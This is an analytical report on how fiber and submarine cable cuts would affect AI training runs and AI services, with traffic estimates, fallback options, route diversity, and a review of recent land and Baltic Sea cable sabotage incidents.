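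This only works if the larger campus can get a complete copy of the model. Data parallelism doesn't guarantee that, because some versions, including the one Meta uses across buildings, save memory by dividing the stored weights among all the chips in the run. After a partition, each building would have to load the missing weights from a checkpoint it could still reach. Another version keeps a full copy in each building, and Meta is considering it for longer distances because it sends less data between buildings. A pipeline is the worst case because each campus would have only some of the layers. The company would have to reload the whole model onto fewer chips and reorganize the job, or pause training if the model didn't fit.

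Training separately keeps all the chips busy on the run, but the two copies of the model drift apart. For an interruption of minutes, this is what DiLoCo does by design. But a week at 4.8 seconds a step is 126,000 steps, about 250 times the longest interval that Epoch AI cites for DiLoCo. The merged model might be worse than either copy, in which case the company would have to keep one and discard the other. Even in Decoupled DiLoCo, a learner that has been out for too long gets a fresh copy of the model from a healthy learner before it rejoins, rather than merging its old one.

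The best response therefore depends mainly on how long the break lasts. The sites can train separately for minutes or perhaps an hour, but if the break lasts days or weeks, it is better to continue only at the larger campus. Once the fiber works again, the returning site can rejoin quickly. It needs the weights and the optimizer's records, which together are about three times the size of the model. For Epoch AI's model that is 3.5 petabits, which a 6-petabit-per-second link could deliver in about 0.6 seconds.

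Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over distant sites than pretraining. Some sites can generate attempts at tasks while another updates the model, and the attempts can come from a version of the model that is several steps out of date. The company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way with more than 800 machines connected over the internet, according to Epoch AI. Such a run can tolerate a large loss of bandwidth, but a complete break would slow it. The site that updates the model could continue only as fast as it could generate attempts with its own chips, and generating attempts for INTELLECT-2 took four times as much compute as updating the model.

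### Whether developers will spread training at all

Cutting the links between sites threatens only training runs that use more than one site, and Epoch AI expects developers to prefer a single large campus when they can get one. Long links add points of failure and complicate the software, and building at many sites means dealing with many permitting authorities. A single campus is also less risky if the technology changes, because it can run any training method that works across distant sites, as well as some that don't. The developer Crusoe, for example, has planned a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming that could grow to 10 gigawatts.

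Cost isn't a serious reason to avoid long links. Epoch AI estimates that the network it describes would cost $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the server racks. Building the whole network twice, ideally with the second set of fiber on independent routes, would cost less than half a percent of the total.

Companies spread training across sites mainly to get enough power. Utilities hesitate to commit several gigawatts to one customer, and large grid connections can take years. Microsoft and Meta both give power as a reason for training across regions, and both have spent heavily on the links between sites. Epoch AI itself expects companies to use several sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts. So companies probably do prefer to train on one campus, but some large runs will still be spread across several.

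Epoch AI expects the individual sites in a distributed cluster to range from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts. If a partition separated two or three linked gigawatt campuses, each could continue a large run by itself. A partition could do more harm to a developer with 23 small sites, because two badly placed breaks could leave no connected group with more than about half of the chips. The larger group could still continue the run at about half speed until a crew repaired one of the links.

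## What AI services need from the network

A training run can continue for weeks behind a broken cable, but an AI service is worthless to customers who can't reach it. The chips compute each answer after the question arrives, so a provider can't stock up on answers in advance. (Some customers send large batches of work and can wait a day for the results. A short outage costs them little.)

Customers can need very little bandwidth, though. A large model performs tens or hundreds of billions of calculations to produce one token of about two bytes. The model's weights are much larger, but they stay on the campus. A text service may therefore keep running even if a cut leaves only a small fraction of the campus's normal bandwidth.

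### The traffic from 100,000 chips

Imagine a campus where 100,000 chips do nothing but inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, put the output of current hardware at roughly 10,000 tokens per second per chip, or less, and allow two bytes per token:

- 100,000 chips × 10,000 tokens per second = 1 billion tokens per second.
- 1 billion tokens per second × 2 bytes = 2 gigabytes, or 16 gigabits, per second.

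The fiber pair in Ciena and Meta's Pacific trial carried 18 terabits per second. The campus would use less than a thousandth of that capacity, even while producing 2.6 quadrillion tokens a month, twice the 1.3 quadrillion that Google reported for all its products in October 2025. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's figure mostly reflects computing effort, so it overstates what users receive.

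Real services, however, send more bytes per token than this. Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, analyzed tests for 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards. Streamed answers took 398 to 440 bytes per token, because each small piece of text travels with labels and other data. At 420 bytes per token, the campus would send 3.4 terabits per second, or nearly a fifth of a fiber pair's capacity. A provider short of bandwidth could avoid most of this extra traffic by sending each answer in larger pieces.

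Other kinds of work change the figure, and some reverse the direction of the traffic. Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, found that downloads made up anywhere from 0% to 100% of the traffic, depending on the task and its phase. The following estimates are for the same 100,000 chips, except that the last one counts agents:

| Work | Assumption | Traffic | Share of one fiber pair |
|---|---|---|---|
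| Text, tightly packed | 2 bytes per token | 16 gigabits per second | 0.1% |
| Text, streamed | 420 bytes per token | 3.4 terabits per second | 19% |
| Long prompts | 20 input tokens per output token, 5 bytes each | 0.8 terabits per second | 4% |
| Making images | 700 kilobytes per second per chip | 0.56 terabits per second | 3% |
| Analyzing video | Ten 1.3-megabyte clips per chip every 5 seconds | 2.1 terabits per second | 12% |
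| Browsing the web | A million agents, each loading a 3-megabyte page every 10 seconds | 2.4 terabits per second | 13% |

Prompts use few bytes per token because they arrive in one piece. Bouazizi reports 4.4 to 5.4 bytes per input token, so a 100,000-token document is about half a megabyte. The image figure is the peak that Sarbakysh and Moskvin recorded when requests arrived every two seconds, and the table assumes that every chip sends at that peak rate all the time. Newer chips could make images faster than the ones in the test. Video needed less bandwidth than images because the chips computed for longer between outputs.

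Network traffic from agents is harder to estimate because agents can run in different places. Bouazizi's personal assistant agent ran on the user's side and called a distant model, sending the accumulated context with its requests. It uploaded 176 kilobytes and downloaded 354 kilobytes per task. An agent that browses from inside the data center exchanges less data with its user, but it has to download every page it reads.

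These are rough numbers, but none of them comes close to filling one fiber pair, and Meta's Anjana cable has 24.

### A small test of inference and training

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published measurements from two servers with two chips each and a 100-gigabit link between them. Training an 8-billion-parameter model across both servers sent an average of about 1 gigabyte per second over the link. Inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, about 100,000 times less, with brief spikes when requests arrived.

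A test on four chips can't show how a large cluster behaves. The models in the test fit on one or two chips, but production services often spread a model over dozens of chips in several nodes, and those nodes exchange far more than 10 kilobytes per second. A busy service would also get requests much more often than every two seconds, the rate in one of the text tests.

The test does support the narrower claim that copies of a model can answer separate requests without exchanging anything, while copies in training have to keep exchanging gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rough estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, also gives a ratio of about 100,000. But the estimates in the table are a better guide to the traffic that leaves a campus than the test, which measured only traffic between two nodes.

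### What a 10,000 km detour does

A 10,000 km detour adds 100 milliseconds to each round trip, so the total added delay depends on how many round trips a task makes in sequence. A question sent over a connection that is already open needs one, and setting up a new secure connection typically takes two more.

| Task | Normal time | Extra round trips' worth of delay | Time with the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
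| First words of a chat answer | 0.35 seconds | 1 to 3 | 0.45 to 0.65 seconds |
| Whole chat answer | 6.9 seconds | 1 to 3 | 7.0 to 7.2 seconds |
| Voice reply | 1 second | 1 | 1.1 seconds |
| Coding agent, 24 prompts | 900 seconds | 24 to 72 | 902 to 907 seconds |
| 200 quick database lookups in a row | 4 seconds | 200 | 24 seconds |

The chat times come from a test by Bouazizi without added delay. The coding example comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who gave an agent one task and recorded 24 prompts over 15 minutes. The voice and database rows are invented.

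Voice is the ordinary use most sensitive to delay, because people notice pauses in conversation. But in tests reported in *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* (Kundu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a voice assistant's slowest replies took a few seconds to begin even on a nearly perfect network. An extra tenth of a second of network delay would make little difference to that assistant, though it would matter more to a faster one.

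Chained tool calls can slow down badly when the tools are quick and far from the model. Bouazizi reports that the response time of simple agents, which passed messages without running a model, rose almost exactly in line with the round-trip delay. A provider can avoid the problem by running the tools near the model, unless a customer in another country has to keep its database there.

Congestion does more harm than distance. When many users move to the surviving cables, routers start to drop packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Hernández and Reviriego (2026), in *A Brief Overview of Non-Terrestrial Networks (Updated 2026)*, give a standard approximation for the speed of one long transfer:

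**speed ≈ packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √share of packets lost)**

With 1,500-byte packets, a round trip of 0.2 seconds and one packet in a billion lost, a transfer runs at 1.9 gigabits per second. Doubling the round trip halves that to 0.95. If the loss then rises to one packet in a million, the speed falls to 30 megabits per second. (The formula describes a single connection using a traditional protocol, and companies often use several connections at once.)

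Network congestion slows uploads the most. Bouazizi's tests included a simulated congested network with a capacity of 1 megabit per second, long delays and 3% packet loss. A chat answer took 46% longer, but the response to an uploaded video took almost 50 seconds instead of five. Users on such a network would have slower service, as Microsoft's cloud customers did in September 2025 after cables broke in the Red Sea.

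### Satellite and microwave links as a fallback

If every cable fails, satellites can replace a small part of the lost capacity. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite network, had more than 11,000 satellites in October 2026. Its satellites orbit low enough to keep delays short, and Converge Digest's *Starlink* (2025) gives a median of about 26 milliseconds in the United States. Geostationary satellites orbit much higher, at 35,786 km, and Hernández and Reviriego calculate a round trip of at least 477 milliseconds. On a simulated geostationary link, Bouazizi's AI personal assistant took an average of 24.4 seconds per task instead of 11.4, but it finished every task.

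A campus that sends answers to customers depends on upload speed, and most satellite terminals upload more slowly than they download. ISPreview's *SpaceX Updates on Starlink’s V3 Broadband and V2 Mobile Satellite Plans* (2026) lists uploads of about 15 to 35 megabits per second for a British home plan. Amazon advertises uploads of up to 400 megabits per second for the largest terminal on its Leo network, which is still under construction. Starlink's *Progress 2025* describes a much larger Community Gateway, which can serve a town at 10 gigabits per second in each direction.

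Suppose each customer receives 50 tokens per second at 420 bytes per token:

| Link | Upload speed | Customers receiving answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink home terminal | 15 to 35 megabits per second | 90 to 210 |
| Amazon Leo Ultra terminal | 400 megabits per second | 2,400 |
| Starlink Community Gateway | 10 gigabits per second | 60,000 |
| One fiber pair | 18 terabits per second | 107 million |

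Even a home terminal would let engineers log in to an isolated campus and restart a job. A gateway could support a reduced text service, especially if the provider packed its tokens more tightly.

Satellites can't replace a cable for bulk data. Sending a petabyte would take more than nine days through a Community Gateway and about seven and a half minutes through the fiber pair. Adding terminals helps only until they use up the capacity of the satellites overhead. In July 2025 the whole Starlink network had a capacity of about 450 terabits per second, according to Converge Digest, which is less than Anjana's 500. Starlink spreads that capacity over most of the planet, and by September 2026 it had 13.6 million subscribers.

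Starlink is growing quickly, with a second batch of 26 V3 satellites following the first in November 2026. CircleID's *SpaceX Deploys First 26 Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship* reports that SpaceX designed each V3 satellite to add 1 terabit per second. That figure is for data going down to users, and Converge Digest gives the capacity for data coming up from them as 160 gigabits per second. A campus with a V3 satellite's entire uplink to itself would have less than 1% of the capacity of a fiber pair.

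Microwave links, which send data by radio between dishes on high ground, have replaced cables over short distances. Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast, had to rely on a microwave link of 2.2 gigabits per second in February 2023, after both of its submarine cables broke. The cables had carried 8 to 9 gigabits per second, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Phone calls were unstable and the internet was slow.

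Chunghwa Telecom then expanded the link, which it runs. When both cables were out of service again in early 2025, the link could carry 12.6 gigabits per second, and peak traffic was 9.5. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Chunghwa switched it on within an hour and had nine satellite dishes in reserve. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said in *Taiwan-Matsu Subsea Cable No.2 Completely Broken* that government agencies, banks and hospitals would have priority. After another break in 2026, phone and internet services on Dongyin, one of the islands, kept working normally, but residents lost cable television, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Taiwan Tests Backup Communications After Cable Break Near China*.

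A fallback can therefore fully replace a cable if someone has built enough capacity beforehand. Tonga lacked that capacity in 2022, when a volcanic eruption broke its cable. Traffic returned to its earlier level only after crews repaired the cable 38 days later (Cloudflare, *Internet is back in Tonga after 38 days of outage*, 2022). Matsu also uses very little bandwidth by AI standards. The campus of 100,000 chips would need about 270 microwave links like Matsu's to stream text at full speed, and microwave links can't cross an ocean.

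### Who loses

When customers can't connect, the provider loses revenue, starting with those who pay by the token. Subscribers have usually paid for the month already, although they may want refunds or cancel. The provider's costs hardly fall during the outage. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for computing capacity to run its Claude models, according to ABI Research's *SpaceX's IPO*. A provider with a contract like this might well owe the money even if its customers couldn't connect.

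Users abroad lose the service unless the provider has another data center on their side of the break with a copy of the model and enough spare chips. Those who lose it have to switch to a competitor they can still reach or run a smaller model on their own machines.

The chips still work after the cables are cut, so the provider can use them for research or training until the customers come back. Reinforcement learning is an especially good fit because it consists mostly of inference, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out. Pretraining is less certain to work because a cluster built for inference may not have fast enough connections between its nodes. Any isolated run also requires the data and software to be on the campus already.

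An attacker who cut off a rival company's foreign customers could give the rival's researchers more chips for the first weeks. In the long run, the lost revenue would leave the rival with less money for research.

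## Redundancy, route diversity and spare capacity

A broken cable interrupts an AI service only if the traffic cannot be rerouted. Whether it can be depends on three properties of the network. Redundancy means having more links than the traffic needs. Route diversity means having several paths that share no duct, bridge, landing point or stretch of seabed, so that one event cannot cut them all. Spare capacity is the unused bandwidth on the remaining links when one fails.

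A network can have redundancy, route diversity or spare capacity without the others. Two cables in the same trench are redundant but not diverse, because one excavator can break both. Two cables on opposite sides of a country are diverse, but if both are full, losing either one means dropping half the traffic. A single half-empty cable has spare capacity, but that capacity is lost if the cable breaks.

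### Three routes in one duct

Suppose a campus has three fiber routes, and each is out of service 1% of the time, or about 3.7 days a year. If the routes fail independently, the chance that all three are down at a given moment is:

- 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

That comes to about 32 seconds a year. But if all three routes run through one duct and damage to that duct causes every outage, they are down together 1% of the time, the same as a single route.

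Most real networks have routes that are partly shared. Suppose three routes are each down 1% of the time and are separate except for one bridge, where damage causes a tenth of each route's downtime. All three are then down together about 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, which is about a thousand times as often as if they failed independently.

These calculations work for accidents. A saboteur can cut three independent routes on the same night, so the "one in a million" figure doesn't apply to a deliberate attack. Route diversity still helps, because the saboteur has to reach three places instead of one.

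### Four cables with room to spare

Suppose four cables on separate routes can each carry 100 terabits per second, and their combined traffic peaks at 200. The table also shows what happens if that peak grows to 320 and nobody adds capacity.

| Cables lost | Capacity left | Dropped when traffic is 200 | Dropped when traffic is 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | Nothing | 20 (6%) |
| 2 | 200 | Nothing | 120 (38%) |
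| 3 | 100 | 100 (50%) | 220 (69%) |
| 4 | 0 | Everything | Everything |

The cables and their routes are the same in both cases. Only traffic has grown, so a network that could once lose two cables and still carry all its traffic can no longer do so after losing one.

An operator that has to drop half its traffic can delay backups and bulk copies between data centers for a day and keep carrying a chatbot's answers, which can't wait. The campus of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would stream text at 3.4 terabits per second, so one surviving cable could carry the output of 29 such campuses. An AI service could therefore keep running through a loss of capacity that slowed almost everything else in the country, provided its owner had a right to use the remaining capacity.

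### How traffic moves to another route

Some rerouting is automatic. Polk (2024) explains in *Attempted Internet Sabotage in France Shows the Importance of Internet Resilience* that packets can take different paths across the internet. When a link fails, routers send them another way. Separate companies' networks coordinate this through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each network sends its neighbors a list of the destinations it can reach. After a cut, a network withdraws the routes it has lost, and its neighbors switch to other routes.

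In *Disjoint in Name Only*, Sahoo and Acharya (2026) examined BGP withdrawals around five incidents of physical damage in 2024. They tested whether pairs of networks that depended on the same damaged infrastructure withdrew routes within the same minute, and none of the 12 pairs did. Some networks withdrew routes in separate bursts, and one kept withdrawing them for the whole hour. The path a customer's data takes may therefore change several times before it settles.

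Rerouting also depends on contracts. One company's network normally carries another's traffic only if the two have an agreement, so a cloud company that wants a backup has to arrange it in advance. It can lease capacity on a second cable or agree with another cable's owner to carry each other's traffic in an emergency. *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience* (2026), a policy paper on undersea cables, stresses that a physical connection isn't enough without such agreements, free capacity and compatible equipment. A company that starts negotiating after a break will have to compete for capacity with the damaged cable's other users.

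Rerouting can also cause congestion on cables that nobody has damaged. For example, a northern, a central and a southern route might each have a capacity of 100 terabits per second and carry 60, 70 and 50. If the northern route fails, routers might send all its traffic to the central one because that is the next shortest path. The central route then has 130 terabits per second to carry and drops 30. Customers already using that route lose packets, even though the southern route is half empty. If engineers instead send 20 of the displaced terabits per second to the central route and 40 to the southern one, each carries 90 and no traffic is dropped. BGP doesn't account for how full a route is, so engineers or additional software have to do this balancing.

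Berthelot and Deutsch (2024) report in *Newest Olympic attack cuts French broadband internet lines* that the cloud provider OVHcloud had slower connections between Europe and the Asia-Pacific region after cuts to French land cables in 2024.

### Fiber routes that companies share

Companies often put their fiber in the same conduits, because sharing one costs much less than digging another. The best-known study of this, *InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015), mapped the long-haul fiber of 20 providers in the United States from the companies' own maps and from public records such as permits, leases and environmental reports. The map had 542 conduits linking 273 cities and towns, mostly along roads and railways.

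Ninety percent of these conduits carried fiber for at least two of the 20 providers, more than half for at least four, and 12 conduits for more than 17. Actual sharing was probably higher, because tracing internet traffic across the map revealed 13 more users of a conduit with 18 known ones.

These figures measure how many companies one cut would affect. Most of those companies have other routes, so the figures don't show how many customers would lose service. Durairajan and colleagues did not publish an estimate of how many cuts would split the American network, partly because of the security implications, but they considered a split very unlikely if undersea cables are counted as alternative routes. They also found that a provider could avoid most of the shared risk around the 12 busiest conduits by using just one or two additional existing conduits.

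The map is more than a decade old, and it leaves out the private backbones that cloud companies have built since. New fiber may not add new routes, though, because builders still tend to follow roads and railways. *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (2026) assumes that all the providers along a stretch of road or railway share one corridor, because exact locations weren't available. This may exaggerate the risk, since two companies can bury cables on opposite sides of a highway, but a flood or landslide could still reach both.

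Sahoo and Acharya looked for the same problem worldwide by comparing the buildings in which 47 network operators connect to other networks. Operators from the same region had about four times as much overlap as operators from different regions. Eighteen of the 47 operators were at a single site, so 153 of the 1,081 possible pairs shared it. A fire or power failure there could affect a customer's main and backup providers at once.

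A study of 68 submarine cable systems on 12 intercontinental routes measured how often pairs of cables on the same route came ashore within 25 km of each other. The share ranged from 31% of pairs to 100%, which two routes reached. Changing the distance to 10 or 50 km changed each route's figure by at most 20 percentage points.

This measure flagged 10 of 11 pairs of cables damaged in the same incidents in 2024. That result is less impressive because some of the pairs were in the Red Sea, where 81% of all pairs come ashore close together. A 25 km zone is also much wider than a typical trench or the path of one anchor. A single accident may not damage two cables in the same zone, but an earthquake or a saboteur with a day to work could.

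When a company buys a backup route from a second supplier, both suppliers' fiber may run through the same trench. Ordinary connection tests won't reveal this, so the company has to ask both suppliers where their fiber runs and get the answers in writing.

### Deliberate cuts on land

People have cut land fiber on purpose many times. In April 2009, cuts in California interrupted phone and internet service for tens of thousands of homes and hundreds of businesses (Walsh 2009, *Fiber Cable Sabotage Underscores Physical Security Vulnerabilities*). They also disrupted emergency calls and hospitals' electronic records in three counties (California Healthline, *Vandalism Cuts Off Access to 911 Calls, E-Health Records*). Voice and data services were working again early the next morning, although crews still had repairs to finish. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Walsh that falling trees and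 careless digging did more damage to phone networks than saboteurs did.

In a more ambitious attack in April 2022, someone cut several long-distance cables in France within about two hours. One carrier called it "unprecedented in its scope", according to Insurance Journal (2022). The Connexion's *Tens of thousands of French homes lose internet as vandals cut cables* (2022) reported that about 100,000 customers of the internet provider Free had slow service or none, but that the disruption was largely over by midday. Two other national carriers reported no problems. An executive at a data center company compared the effect to closing a motorway and sending the cars down ordinary main roads. DatacenterDynamics' *Perpetrators reasoning for April attack on Paris fiber cables still a mystery* later reported that the damage was wider than it first seemed and that no group had claimed responsibility.

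In July 2024, during the Paris Olympics, vandals cut the long-distance network of the French carrier SFR at five points in one night. Up to eight French and foreign operators used that network, according to ABC News' *Vandalism hits communication lines in France, but the Paris Olympics aren't affected* (2024), so damage to one company's cables could affect them all. SFR had built its network in large loops that reroute traffic automatically, and only about 10,000 of its fixed-line customers remained without normal service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Overnight fiber optic sabotage disrupts telecommunications in several French regions*. Several areas had full service again by the afternoon. Polk found at most a tiny drop in measured French internet traffic.

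Recent American cases have hit fewer places but left some customers offline for longer. In June 2025, vandals in California cut 13 cables containing more than 2,600 fibers. More than 50,000 homes and 500 businesses were offline for up to 30 hours, according to the US communications regulator, the FCC (2025). The cables' owner, Charter Communications (2025), said emergency services had lost some of their backup connections. In October 2025, cuts in two states caused outages on the same weekend, one of which lasted from early morning into the afternoon (Broadband Breakfast, *Verizon in Los Angeles and Charter in North Carolina Hit by Network Vandalism*, 2025). In August 2026, thousands of Verizon customers in California lost service (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Vandalized fiber lines cause Verizon service outage for thousands of SoCal customers*, 2026) and got it back the same day (*Verizon Service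 Restored After Vandals Cut Fiber Cables*, 2026).

The cuts in France in 2024 and California in 2025 probably had different effects because they hit different parts of the network. Long-distance cables usually have alternatives, but a home or small business typically has one line to its provider and, if that line is cut, stays offline until a crew splices it. The same is true of a campus with a single fiber route. None of these reports mentions an isolated AI campus, and the closest they come to an effect on AI computing is the slower connections at OVHcloud.

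American telecom companies counted 18,327 attacks on their networks in 2025, 59% more than in 2024, according to NCTA's *Communications Infrastructure Under Attack Across the Country*. The attacks affected 11.8 million customers, or about 640 per incident, which suggests that most of them hit local lines. The count covers every kind of theft and vandalism. Route Fifty's *Attacks on telecom infrastructure are growing, report says* (2026) points to the high price of copper, which thieves sell for scrap. An economist whose work the industry funded estimated that the attacks cost society between $294 million and $1.47 billion, or roughly $16,000 to $80,000 per incident. These totals are good evidence that telecom networks are easy to damage, but they give little reason to think that anyone can isolate a well-connected data center.

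### Three kinds of campus

How much a campus depends on submarine cables varies with its location and its customers:

| Campus | Usual connections | If the country's submarine cables fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inland on a large continent | Land routes in several directions | Training and domestic customers carry on; overseas customers need another data center |
| On an island or peninsula | A few submarine cables, perhaps with land routes in one direction | Local customers keep their service; training continues if its data, software and engineers are local |
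| Built to sell computing abroad | Whatever links lead to its foreign customers | The campus loses most of its business, unless its customers can reach it over land |

Most training in the United States or China by domestic companies belongs in the top row. If the developer's chips, stored data and engineers are all in the same country, no data has to cross an ocean during the run, even if the run is spread over several sites, because fiber on land connects them. Cutting every cable off the American coast would not interrupt a run split between Wisconsin and Georgia. The same reasoning applies to two campuses in China, although the InterTubes map covers only the United States.

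Exceptions would include a developer that keeps its checkpoints abroad, has its best engineers in another country, or uses reinforcement learning on foreign websites. A developer might also rent chips overseas, in which case its training depends on somebody else's connections.

An island campus can also have good connections if enough cables reach the island by different routes. A peninsula may be less well connected than it looks on a map, because a hostile or poorly connected neighbor can make its land routes useless. The extreme case is a country that relies on one cable. Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* reported that damage to a single submarine cable severely disrupted internet service across Syria.

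Cable cuts do the most harm to a campus that sells its compute abroad. A campus in a small country with cheap electricity might sell 90% of its output to customers on another continent. If every cable fails, the chips still work, but those customers can't reach them. Customers training models there could lose their runs at the first fault that needs an engineer, if all their engineers are on the other continent. Even leasing capacity on every cable to its customers won't give the operator route diversity if the cables all come ashore along the same short stretch of coast.

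### New cables, and cables that avoid rivals

Cloud companies are building many new submarine routes. Meta alone has announced Petal across the Atlantic, Candle in the Pacific and Waterworth, which Mok describes as connecting five continents. Mok also expects AI companies such as OpenAI and NVIDIA to invest in cables soon. New cables add capacity, and those that take a new path also add route diversity.

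Companies hold some of the capacity as a precaution. In *The AI Revolution and the Physical Internet* (Bryan, 2026), TeleGeography's Alan Mauldin explains that companies are securing fiber now because they don't know how much traffic AI will create, and cables take too long to build for them to wait until they do. Until that traffic arrives, the fiber is spare capacity that could help after a break. If AI traffic grows as fast as the companies expect, the reserve will disappear, as it did when traffic grew from 200 to 320 terabits per second in the example above. The owners may also keep the spare capacity for themselves.

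Politics increasingly influences where cables go and who makes them. Since 2020, the United States has pressed other countries and companies to avoid Chinese suppliers. Google and Meta planned the Echo and Apricot cables to avoid landing in China and to bypass parts of the South China Sea. Governments worry that a rival could spy on a cable or disconnect it. *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience* accepts that these concerns have some basis but argues that splitting the network into rival blocs would make it less resilient. Excluding suppliers and building parallel routes raises costs, so companies may build fewer cables, especially in poorer regions. Splitting the network also leaves fewer places to send traffic after a break.

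Cable cuts can disrupt more traffic when groups of countries don't share their cables. Suppose there are six cables, each with a capacity of 100 terabits per second, and two groups of countries that each send 150 terabits per second. If the groups share all six cables, losing two leaves 400 terabits per second of capacity, which is enough for all 300 of traffic. If each group uses only its own three cables, a group that loses two has 100 left and must drop a third of its traffic, even though the other group has 150 of unused capacity.

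The paper also argues that cutting cables becomes more attractive once each bloc has its own. When countries share cables, a state that cuts one may slow its own traffic or that of its friends, and separate cables remove that risk.

The argument about diversity is convincing where political exclusion leads to fewer cables or pushes every approved cable through the same waters. It is much weaker for a cable like Apricot. A route that avoids the usual waters adds diversity, whatever the motive, as long as the older cables stay in service and other companies can still use them. The argument about incentives applies mainly to peacetime, as the paper acknowledges. A state already prepared to risk a war over a rival's AI program would probably accept slower internet at home.

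## Cable damage in the Baltic Sea and the problem of proving sabotage

At least 11 submarine cables in the Baltic Sea broke or were damaged between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to the maritime analytics firm Windward, cited in MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026). Governments in the region were alarmed because most of the ships involved had links to Russia or China and it was hard to tell whether the crews had broken the cables on purpose. That doubt would help a state that wanted to disrupt a rival's computing without starting a war, but internet users in the region hardly noticed the damage.

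### Accident, negligence, sabotage and open attack

In an accident, the crew takes reasonable care and the cable breaks anyway, perhaps because a storm tears loose an anchor in good condition. Negligence means the crew or the owner failed to take reasonable care, for example by sailing with a worn anchor brake or never checking why the ship had slowed down. Deniable sabotage is deliberate damage disguised as an accident or carried out in secret. In an open attack, a state breaks a cable without trying to hide it.

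The network reroutes traffic the same way whatever damaged the cable, but a government's response depends on the cause. An accident usually ends with an insurance claim, while an open attack could start a war. Deniable sabotage appeals to an attacker because the victim may have to treat it as an accident.

To blame a state for sabotage, investigators have to show both that someone broke the cable on purpose and that the state ordered it. Alarm about sabotage in the Baltic began in September 2022, when explosions destroyed three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, built to carry Russian gas to Germany. The explosions were clearly deliberate, and many people initially blamed Russia. German prosecutors have since indicted a Ukrainian man who was a special forces officer at the time, and Ukraine denies any role.

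When a dragged anchor breaks a cable, investigators can often identify the ship quickly because ships broadcast their positions. Proving sabotage is harder, because the broken cable looks much the same whether the crew was careless or following orders.

### Five ships in just over two years

Investigators have linked the main incidents since Nord Stream to five ships:

| Date | Ship | What it damaged, and time out of service where known | Finding on cause |
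|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Newnew Polar Bear | Three data cables; Balticconnector gas pipeline (about six and a half months) | No ruling on intent; Hong Kong dropped the main charge |
| November 2024 | Yi Peng 3 | BCS East-West Interlink (10 days); C-Lion1 (10 days) | No proof of intent |
| December 2024 | Eagle S | Five cables, including C-Lion1 (12 days) and the Estlink 2 power cable (about six months) | No verdict yet |
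| January 2025 | Vezhen | A Latvian data cable (33 days) | Not sabotage, according to Swedish prosecutors |
| December 2025 | Fitburg | Two data cables | Intentional, according to a Finnish court; the captain plans to appeal |

The table lists 13 cable faults. Two were on C-Lion1, which links Finland and Germany, so the ships damaged 12 different cables, consistent with Windward's count of "at least 11". The repair times for C-Lion1 and the other named data cables come from a timeline by Aben and Vaquero Ortiz (2025) of RIPE NCC, the organization that allocates internet addresses in Europe.

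The Newnew Polar Bear, a container ship registered in Hong Kong, was leaving the Baltic to return to China. Ship-tracking data in IEEE ComSoc's *Intentional or Accident* show it crossing a Swedish-Estonian cable in the afternoon, then a Russian cable, a gas pipeline and a Finnish-Estonian cable, in less than nine hours. The Russian operator recorded the damage to its cable about ten minutes after the ship passed. Finnish investigators found that the ship was missing an anchor, followed a trail of more than 50 miles across the seabed and recovered the anchor.

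A year later, the BCS East-West Interlink between Sweden and Lithuania failed on a Sunday morning, and C-Lion1 failed within 24 hours. The two cables cross on the seabed (Aben, *Does the Internet Route Around Damage?*), so they were less separate than their endpoints suggest. Suspicion fell on a Chinese ship, the Yi Peng 3, which had dragged its anchor more than 180 nautical miles (333 km) over a day and a half. Germany and Poland soon said sabotage was likely, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe nations investigate cut cables in the Baltic Sea*. European investigators boarded the ship, but Mok reports that China led the inquiry and that Chinese officials were present when the crew answered questions.

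On Christmas Day 2024, the Eagle S, a Cook Islands-flagged oil tanker, did the most expensive damage. Finnish officers boarded the tanker by helicopter and seized it. Finnish customs and the European Commission described it as part of Russia's shadow fleet, the many aging ships with obscure owners that carry Russian oil despite sanctions. The owners of Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, are claiming €55.3 million for repairs and about €50 million for lost income, according to *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026).

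On January 26, 2025, a cable between Latvia and the Swedish island of Gotland broke. Sweden seized a cargo ship, the Vezhen, but released it a week later after prosecutors concluded that bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship had caused the break.

The Fitburg left Saint Petersburg for Israel on December 30, 2025. By the next morning it had dragged its anchor chain and anchor shank about 130 km along the bottom of the Gulf of Finland. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the chain and shank passed over nine power and data cables and a gas pipeline. Two data cables between Finland and Estonia were damaged, and Finland seized this ship too.

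### What the cuts did to internet traffic

The best measurements are from the two cable cuts of November 2024. RIPE NCC runs a worldwide network of measuring devices, and more than 800 of the larger ones exchange test signals every four minutes, according to Aben and Vaquero Ortiz. When the cable between Sweden and Lithuania failed, latency between the two countries rose by about 10 to 20 milliseconds. The loss of C-Lion1 added about 5 milliseconds between Finland and Germany. Neither failure significantly increased packet loss at the time.

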